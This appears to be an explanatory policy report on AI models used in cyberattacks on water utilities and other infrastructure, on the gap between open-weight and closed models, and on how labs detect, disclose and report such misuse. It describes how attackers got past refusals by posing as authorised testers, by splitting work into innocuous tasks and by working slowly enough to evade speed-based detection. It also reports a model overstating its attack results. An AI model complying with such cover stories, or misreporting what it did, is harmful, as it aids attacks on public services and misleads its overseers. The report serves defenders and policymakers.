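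Public bodies could fill some of the gap. A presidential order of 2 June told US agencies to help local utilities and other small operators get AI security tools, S&P Global reports, and the association of publicly owned power utilities has begun helping its members assess their office and plant systems. CISA would be the natural coordinator, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had sharply cut the agency's funding and staff and proposed further cuts.

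### Testing AI on a simulated water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran the most relevant published test of AI for water defence. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which the lab runs for CISA. They wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders copy a known attacker's methods to see whether their protections would stop or detect the attack.

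The researchers connected Claude to a set of prepared software tools and described the attack they wanted in ordinary language. Claude turned the description into a chain of actions on the simulated network. When a tool failed, Claude switched to another known technique that did the same job. In *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, Anthropic reports PNNL's estimate that using Claude this way cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

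The time saved matters because an exercise is most useful when defenders can repeat it. A utility that changes a firewall rule can rerun the same attack that afternoon to see whether the change worked, which most utilities would never do if each attack took several weeks.

But the result measures how fast the researchers could prepare an attack, not how much safer the plant became. The three-hour figure is also an estimate with no comparison group. The Monterrey intruder relied on the same persistence Claude showed here after a tool failed, so the test is as much evidence of dual use as of defensive value. The models' failures in Simbian's test also suggest that skill at attacking doesn't automatically carry over to spotting attacks. A better trial would give one group of plant defenders an AI model and another group none, run the same attacks against both, and compare how quickly each group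 noticed and contained them.

### Controls that limit any attacker

Dragos recommends that operators follow the five critical controls for industrial cybersecurity published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. These controls apply whether a person or a model is typing the commands.

| SANS control | What a utility does | Effect on an intrusion like Monterrey |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response plan | Decides in advance who can disconnect the plant from the office, and practises running it by hand | Staff can cut off the gateway when they discover a breach in the office, and keep the water flowing |
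| Defensible architecture | Separates the office and plant networks, and allows only necessary connections | An ordinary office computer cannot open the gateway's login page |
| Network visibility and monitoring | Learns what normal plant traffic looks like and investigates changes | A burst of failed logins raises an alert, as does an unusual command to a PLC |
| Secure remote access | Sends staff and vendors through one monitored entry point with multi-factor authentication | A guessed or stolen password is not enough |
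| Risk-based vulnerability management | Deals first with flaws that an intruder can reach and that could affect the process | The gateway gets attention before a device that nobody outside the plant can reach |

Utilities sometimes only partly separate their networks, a practice called segmentation. A firewall between the office and the plant does little if it lets every office computer reach the gateway. Utilities should also divide the plant network itself, so that someone who takes over one machine cannot reach every controller. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos advises utilities to watch "east-west" traffic, which passes between machines inside the control network. A utility that monitors only its outer boundary would miss an intruder already inside.

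Strong authentication can be awkward to add to old equipment. If a gateway accepts only a single password, its owner can put a separate login server in front of it and require a second factor there. A long, unique password would still help in the meantime, since the software in Monterrey tried default passwords and guesses based on information about the victim.

AI does change which controls utilities should fund first. In Kauffman's *CISA executive warns OT sector*, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said the basics of defence still apply but attackers can now work at a scale defenders are not used to. A utility's only technician might not read an alert until the next morning, far too late for an attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's mock factory. A small utility should therefore usually fix its network boundaries and logins before it buys monitoring,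 because secure boundaries and logins work without anyone watching.

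## Do a lab's safeguards matter if open-weight models follow?

A lab's safeguards still matter, but mainly for abilities that open-weight models do not have yet. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Open-weight models can probably already do much of what Claude did in Monterrey, so tighter controls on newer closed models will not keep those abilities from a determined intruder. The controls can delay access to stronger abilities, and the gap between open and closed models looks widest on industrial tasks.

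### What happens to safeguards after a download

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. When a lab runs a model on its own servers, it can scan requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the lab can't see how it is used. AISI points out that this loss of oversight is permanent, because people can keep and share copies even if the developer later regrets the release. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

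Some control remains because the largest open models are hard to run at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, storing them would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Many users will therefore pay a hosting company, which could run classifiers and ban customers much as a lab does. A careful attacker would look for a company that does neither, or rent the machines and load the model themselves.

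Defenders like open models for the same reasons. A utility could run one on its own machines without sending details of its network to anyone, and the developer could not change or withdraw it.

### What a developer can do before release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so the developer has to do most of the safety work before release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends testing for specific high-risk abilities and controlling those, instead of treating every open model as equally dangerous. The developer should assume that users will remove the model's refusals, so a useful test measures what the model can do without them.

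A developer can also leave material about attacks out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could help an attacker. This is harder for cyber because attacks can use ordinary programming knowledge. The Monterrey framework, for example, relied on common functions for reading directories and databases. A user can also supply missing facts later, or the model can look them up, as Claude did with the gateway's documentation. Filtering could plausibly remove specialised knowledge, such as how to exploit a particular controller, but defenders would lose it too.

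The third option is a staged release, in which the developer runs the model as a service before publishing the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model beat all others on the security benchmark CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests. Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that such measures become harder to enforce once the weights are downloaded. Anthropic's researchers later found the safeguards weak.

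Two weeks is long enough to find a serious mistake in the model, but far too short for most plants to install a patch. Testers can also use the time to warn outsiders, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers reported on it on 23 July, but they had no authority over Moonshot, a Beijing company. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports.

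### How far behind are open models?

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that scored about the same as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer of those tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

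Other groups get similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Lyptus Research put the general lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For the newer GLM-5.3, NIST estimates a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven, using an index of several tests. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference.

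The two governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one model in more detail. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It was further behind at writing exploits. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

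UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only the V8 tasks and has a wide margin of error. The model also completed the corporate network once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 40%.

The evaluators also switched off the closed models' external safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers do not get that version. The measured gap between closed and open models is therefore the extra ability that safeguards have to keep from attackers. It does not measure which model would be more useful to an attacker, because an open model that completes one attack in ten is more useful than a more capable model that blocks every attempt.

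More recent tests, and the industrial ones described earlier, give very different gaps:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of writing working exploits | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Claude Mythos: 14% of attempts |
| Vals's attack through one company's network into another's | DeepSeek: 21 of 31 objectives | GPT-6 Sol with vetted access: 27 of 31 |
| Frenos's planning of industrial attacks | Best of four: 36.2% of attempts | Best of six: 92.9% of attempts |
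| PLCBench, sustaining a harmful state | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 5 of 48 episodes | GPT-5.5: 38 of 48 episodes |

The first row comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and the second from Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a near-tie with a downloadable model supports Anthropic's case for caution, but other testers have also found GLM-5.3 strong. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model. Japan's AI safety institute rated it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

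Closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both models got through it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. There were no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps.

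### The argument that restrictions mostly hurt defenders

Critics of restrictions argue that attackers banned by a lab will switch to open models, which they can run privately where nobody can monitor or ban them. Meanwhile, defenders who follow the rules still face refusals and have to apply for access. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks such private agents could help criminals with many parts of their work at once, from breaking in to expanding their access. On this view, a lab that drives attackers away also loses its best chance to see what they are doing.

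After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with American frontier models and then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In June, the US export directive led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommend open models as one way to protect against this happening again.

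Z.ai similarly argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but prices support the argument. In Vals's tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that Vals's chief executive thinks the lower cost gives defenders a strong reason to choose open models. The article adds that limits on closed models may work less well than their developers hoped.

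### The argument that restrictions buy time

Supporters of restrictions reply that a delay is still useful. Defenders can find and fix flaws in the meantime, and attackers who switch to open-weight models still need computing power and the skill to use it.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time before open-weight models follow. A post that Mediafax reproduces describes a study of 13 large firms with early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer, although Anthropic chose the 13 firms and the study doesn't measure how many flaws were repaired.

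Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's two-week delay ended in late August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treated the new model as putting similar abilities in public hands. If they are right, the head start lasted less than five months. If, as before, finding and repairing a flaw takes four months and a plant stops for maintenance once a year, the chance that it stops in the remaining three weeks is about 6%.

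Published security fixes can also help attackers until users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Plants normally wait far longer for fixes than Firefox users do. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for connected devices, told SecureWorld that cheap open models would hit industrial systems hardest because owners patch and monitor them less. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the slower patching at plants supports it. A plant with a few months to prepare would do better to close off its gateway than to wait for patches.

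Cost is a weaker part of the argument. AISI estimates that a full run on its corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. Running a large model privately costs more, but an organised criminal group could afford to rent the machines.

Expertise is probably the bigger obstacle. An intruder has to connect an open model to tools, keep it working through a long attack and notice when it is wrong. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, but that many of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use were not very good. The need for expertise will shrink as people publish better software for running agents.

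### What the Mexican intruder's choice shows

The intruder in Mexico used Claude and GPT-4.1 although open models were available. They kept using Claude after it refused some requests, so the refusals were evidently less trouble than switching. This is good evidence that attackers do not automatically choose the model with the fewest restrictions. The state-sponsored Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 also used Claude, though it presumably had the money and skill to run an open model.

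But both cases date from when open models were further behind. In January 2026 the newest Opus model was Opus 4.5, and by June anyone could download a model that got about as far as it did in AISI's simulated attacks. Someone planning the same campaign today would give up less capability by choosing an open model.

The Mexican case also provides little evidence of what attackers do when safeguards work. Claude eventually complied with much of what the intruder wanted, and the bans came too late to make them switch tools or stop during the campaign. The intruder turned to ChatGPT when Claude caused difficulties, which suggests that they would switch tools when they had a reason to. But they chose another commercial service rather than an open-weight model, perhaps because it was easiest.

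Published cases may also make commercial models look more popular with attackers than they are. Labs can report only on people who use their services, so they have no record of an intruder who uses a private model. The Mexican evidence is less affected by this bias because it came from the attacker's own server, but it covers only one case.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The most useful evidence would be what attackers do after a ban. They might give up, open a new account, move to another lab or switch to an open model, and only the last clearly supports the critics. When labs close an account, they could share technical indicators so that incident responders and hosting companies can recognise the same attacker later. Investigators could then check which model the attacker was using and whether the attacks had slowed.

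A ban can still reduce attacks if some attackers switch to open-weight models. Suppose a lab bans 100 equally active attackers. If 60 switch and get half as much done, and the other 40 give up, total attack activity falls by 70%. If 95 switch and work almost as well as before, the ban achieves very little, and the burden it places on defenders becomes hard to justify. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers need to measure both how many attackers switch and how well they work afterwards.

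For water utilities, researchers also need to test the newest open models on industrial tasks. The industrial gaps in the table above are much wider than the others, which suggests restrictions may protect plants for longer than offices. But neither set of results includes GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 by name, and refusals may have lowered some of the PLCBench scores. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, also scored little higher on PLCBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so whether a model is open or closed doesn't fully explain the gaps.

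AISI could run both newer models on Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial network, and Zhou and colleagues could add them to PLCBench. They should test the closed models with safeguards on and off, because an attacker has to choose between an open model and the restricted version of a closed one. They could also give each model an office network with a gateway on it, ask only for a general survey, and count how often the model points out the gateway. If open models already do that as often as closed ones, no lab's safeguards can keep this kind of help from intruders.

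## What should a lab do when its model is used in an attack?

A lab that discovers an attacker using its model should save the records, cut off the attacker's access and warn the victims, within hours if it can. It can inform the authorities, publish the case and repair its safeguards over the following days and weeks. Anthropic took most of these steps after it detected an espionage campaign in September 2025. In the Mexican campaign, outside researchers alerted the labs after the thefts, and neither lab has published a full account. California's reporting law was already in force, but it almost certainly did not require either lab to report the Monterrey intrusion. It is less clear whether EU rules did.

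### How the labs found out

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

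The group's software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the busiest times, Claude handled several operations per second.

The Mexican campaign was much slower. Claude Code ran 5,317 commands over about seven weeks, or roughly 100 a day. At two per second, they would have taken about 45 minutes. A detector that flags inhuman speed would probably have overlooked the campaign, which may be why Anthropic missed it.

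When the intruder asked Claude to hide the traces of its work, Claude replied that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", according to a transcript quoted by Claims Journal. The campaign still went on for weeks. A refusal like this should alert the lab as well as the user.

Labs also need a way for outsiders to reach their investigators quickly. Gambit found the evidence in the Mexican case on the attacker's servers, which neither lab could see. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner mercenary group.

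| Step | GTG-1002 | Mexican campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anthropic's monitoring, mid-September 2025 | Gambit, late February 2026 |
| Stop | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it found them | Both labs banned accounts, on dates they have not given |
| Preserve evidence | Anthropic analysed its own records, with Claude's help | Gambit recovered the intruder's files; the labs have released no records |
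| Warn victims | Anthropic notified them "as appropriate" | Neither lab mentioned doing so in its press statements |
| Inform authorities | Anthropic did so during the investigation | Not mentioned either |
| Publish | A 13-page report on 13 November | Comments to journalists in February and May |
| Change safeguards | Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection | Anthropic said it uses such cases to train Claude; OpenAI gave no details |

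The labs seem to have acted within days of hearing from Gambit. Dragos says Gambit recovered the files in late February, and Live Science dates Gambit's first publication to the 24th. Both labs had banned accounts by the time the first press reports appeared. OpenAI also said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models, so it may have noticed something earlier. But the last known break-ins were in mid-February, so any bans prompted by Gambit's findings came too late to stop them.

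In November, Anthropic published the improvements it had made after GTG-1002. About six weeks later, in the Mexican campaign, another user got Claude to attack government networks by claiming to be an authorised tester. A lab should therefore rerun an old attack at different speeds and with a different cover story before it concludes that its new safeguards work.

### Cutting off access

Before closing an account, a lab should copy the conversations, the commands and their results, and the connection and payment records. These may be the best evidence of what happened, because a victim's logs show what an intruder did but not what they asked the model to do.

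The lab then has to decide whether to close all the attacker's known accounts at once or watch them for a while. An attacker who loses one account knows they have been noticed and can hurry to finish the job with another. Waiting may reveal more accounts, but it lets the theft continue. If the attacker is approaching industrial equipment, the lab should close the accounts as soon as it has copied the records, because physical harm would be worse than losing track of the attacker.

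Banning an account does little to stop an attacker who is using somebody else's, and it punishes the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases the lab has to cancel the key, tell the customer about the leak, and look for the same attacker using other keys.

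A ban also leaves the attacker inside any network they have already entered. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had given other teams its access to breached networks for longer operations, and those teams might not have needed Claude.

### Did the Mexican activity continue after the bans?

Similar activity continued, but nobody has shown that the same person was behind it. In September 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a campaign against a transport organisation, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers had obtained a security certificate for one of their servers on 27 February, within days of Gambit's first publication. They breached a victim in April and renewed their infrastructure in June.

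Some of the attackers' server names refer to vaccines and, apparently, to Mexico's foreign ministry and vehicle register, so they still seemed to want government records. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings as background to this campaign but does not say outright that the operator was the same.

CloudSEK, another security company, had examined a server at an address that also appears in Unit 42's report. It attributes the activity, with medium confidence, to a group called Mexican Mafia. It notes that Gambit did not attribute the earlier breaches to that group, but says the overlaps show that the attacker CloudSEK studied is "following the same footsteps", which could mean the same person or an imitator. CloudSEK calls the attackers disciplined and well resourced, while Unit 42 describes a fundamental lack of operational maturity.

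It is also unclear whether the attackers got back into Claude or ChatGPT. They ran NextChat, an open-source program that can connect to many models, on their own server. Unit 42 concludes that they used language models to write scripts when earlier attempts failed, but does not identify the accounts.

If the Monterrey intruder was also behind the April intrusion, the bans did not stop them for long, though the bans may have slowed their work. In April the attackers struggled to collect data and ran numbered scripts, whereas Claude Code had run commands for the earlier intruder and corrected them itself. One intrusion is too little evidence to show that the bans caused the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare the published indicators with their own records and say whether the attackers came back.

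### Warning the victim

The lab may be the only organisation that knows about an intrusion. Check Point Research found that victims' own controls detected none of the operations in its spring 2026 review. All were discovered through an attacker's mistake or a model provider's monitoring. In Monterrey, Claude named the gateway as a target in January, but Gambit did not recover the files until late February. With a warning in January, the utility could have disconnected the gateway and searched its office network.

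The lab should warn the victim quickly, even if the warning is incomplete. Claude found the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, and Anthropic reports later break-ins, by other attackers, that took only two or three hours. A ten-day investigation is reasonable for mapping a campaign but too slow for a first warning. The lab could begin by telling the victim which machines the model appears to have reached, when it reached them and where the connections came from.

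The warning should separate what the lab found in its records from what the model claimed. Claude often overstated its success when GTG-1002 used it, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the results of its commands are better evidence than its summaries. If a lab repeated a false claim, a utility might shut down a plant over a break-in that never happened.

Many small utilities have nobody to receive a lab's warning about an attack. The lab could send it through a national cyber agency or a sector body such as WaterISAC. But an intermediary could cause delays, so the lab should also try to call the operator directly.

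### What to publish

Critics of the GTG-1002 report mainly objected that defenders could not use it. Anthropic left out indicators of compromise, which incident reports normally include, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these indicators as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack.

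Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that Anthropic's report described ordinary techniques and left little room for outside validation. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC" (indicator of compromise). The consultant's complaint is fair. Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques is a weaker objection, because Anthropic itself said the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Its main claim was about how much of the work Claude did, which outsiders could not check.

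Anthropic did not explain the omission in its report, but a lab can have good reasons to hold indicators back:

- Publication tells attackers what investigators know, and they may move before the police or other victims can act.
- An address or file name can identify a victim who wants to stay anonymous.
- With stolen keys, the traffic may appear to come from an innocent customer.
- Some indicators expire quickly. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI agents rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it.

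These are mostly reasons to delay publication or share indicators privately first, not to withhold everything indefinitely. Even short-lived indicators can help a company search its old logs, and some last longer than expected. Unit 42 tracked the attackers it was investigating from February to June through the naming pattern of their servers. Published indicators also let Trend Micro link its findings to the Mexican breaches.

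Anthropic's practice has since improved. Its September 2026 report has sections for indicators, including attackers' internet addresses and domains, and says the company has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. The report covers cases disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but its cyber case studies don't include the Mexican campaign. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and Gambit had already published this one. Even so, only Anthropic can explain when its systems first flagged the intruder and why nobody stopped the attack.

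OpenAI also left important details out of its May statement to Infosecurity Magazine. It said the attacker had used "non-OpenAI models" for the campaign itself, which is a fair description of the models that ran most of the commands. But it did not say how long GPT-4.1 was used to analyse the stolen material, or whether it had noticed this use before Gambit got in touch.

A good report would give those dates, the number of accounts, the failed safeguards and the indicators. It should leave out the wording that got past the model's refusals, because publishing it would help imitators more than defenders.

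### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents involving those models.

| Rules | Reportable incidents | Recipient and deadline | Status during the Mexican campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a public safety authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force from 1 January 2026 |
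| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, closely follows California's definition | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Not in force; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" | Applied to newer models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026 |

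The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, sets deadlines for the last row of the table. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

SB 53 covers only frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers rarely publish that number, so outsiders cannot be sure that GPT-4.1 qualifies. But even if every model in the Mexican campaign qualified, the theft of records would not be a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds:

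- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the second could plausibly cover an attack on a water utility. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Monterrey intruder supervised Claude and corrected it. If a person directed Claude to poison a city's water, the attack might therefore fall outside this part of the definition even if hundreds died, although a separate provision on chemical and biological weapons might apply.

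The EU definition is broader. The failed login did not disrupt the water supply, so the provision on infrastructure does not apply. The stolen records might count as serious harm to property or as an infringement of data protection rights, but EU law does not normally protect the records of a Mexican utility's customers. The case for a report would be much stronger if the victim had been in Europe. The Act's definition is harder to interpret because the code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the definition does not mention.

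Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models, those on the EU market before August 2025, into line with the Act. These include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The table below applies the rules to Monterrey and three invented variations. It assumes that the models are covered and, in the last column, that the utility is in the EU.

| What happens | Report under SB 53, or RAISE from 2027? | Report under the EU rules? |
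|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals records but fails to enter the gateway | No | Arguably, within five days |
| The intruder gets through and stops the pumps for a day | No | Perhaps; the disruption may be serious but not irreversible |
| Unsafe water seriously injures 60 people, and a person directed the model | Probably not | Yes |
| The same injuries occur, and nobody supervised the model | Yes | Yes |

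The lab did not have to report the real Monterrey attack in California, or in New York, where the law had not taken effect, and probably did not have to in the EU. GTG-1002 predates both state laws. The EU reporting duty already applied to newer models, but Anthropic has not published enough about the victims to show whether a report was due. Anthropic says it informed "relevant authorities" but does not name them.

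Whether an attack counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, classes the Monterrey attack as one because of the data theft, even though the attempt on the plant failed. An AI system wrote that assessment and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it has no legal weight, but it is closer to what most people would call an incident.

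The state laws, in particular, don't cover near misses, even though reports of them could help prevent a disaster. Legislators could require a lab to file a short confidential report whenever it confirms that someone has used its model to try to enter the control systems of essential infrastructure. Labs would have to investigate more cases, and regulators might receive many trivial reports. Limiting the duty to confirmed attempts would reduce the number of reports while still covering the Monterrey case.

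### Sharing warnings with utilities and other labs

There are already several ways to share warnings more widely. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Security companies already share findings with each other. Palo Alto Networks, for example, gave its Mexican findings to other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, including some competitors.

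A utility needs to know which of its machines an intruder has reached, while another lab needs details that would help it recognise the same person when they open an account. In Mexico the intruder used Claude and GPT-4.1 together, so each lab saw only part of the operation. If Anthropic had detected the intruder in January and shared connection details, OpenAI could have checked for a matching account and perhaps found the reports on the tax authority.

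Privacy is the more serious objection. The conversations may contain stolen personal data or a user's private work, and automated systems often flag innocent people. In the earlier invented example, a monitoring system flagged 500 legitimate testers and 20 intruders. If one lab shared all 520 names and the others banned them automatically, 500 professionals would lose access at all of those labs. Labs should share only cases that a person has reviewed, send technical details instead of whole conversations, and treat a match as a reason to investigate. A user who loses an account because of another lab's warning should be able to appeal.

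Contacting a utility about its own network raises fewer privacy problems, because the utility already has a right to know who is on it. If the activity is an authorised test, the utility can confirm that, which the lab could not do from the conversation alone. If the test is covert, the lab would need to reach the manager who ordered it without alerting the staff being tested. Some testing firms would still object that the lab had revealed confidential work, so labs should state in their terms that they may contact the owner of a system that appears to be under attack.

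Lawyers may also worry that a warning could be read as admitting that the model helped an attacker, or that a mistaken warning could make a plant shut down needlessly. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses these worries by protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators, provided they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so labs need something more dependable. Any permanent protection should cover sharing a warning in good faith, but not the failures that let the attack happen. Otherwise a lab could escape responsibility for poor safeguards by reporting the attack.
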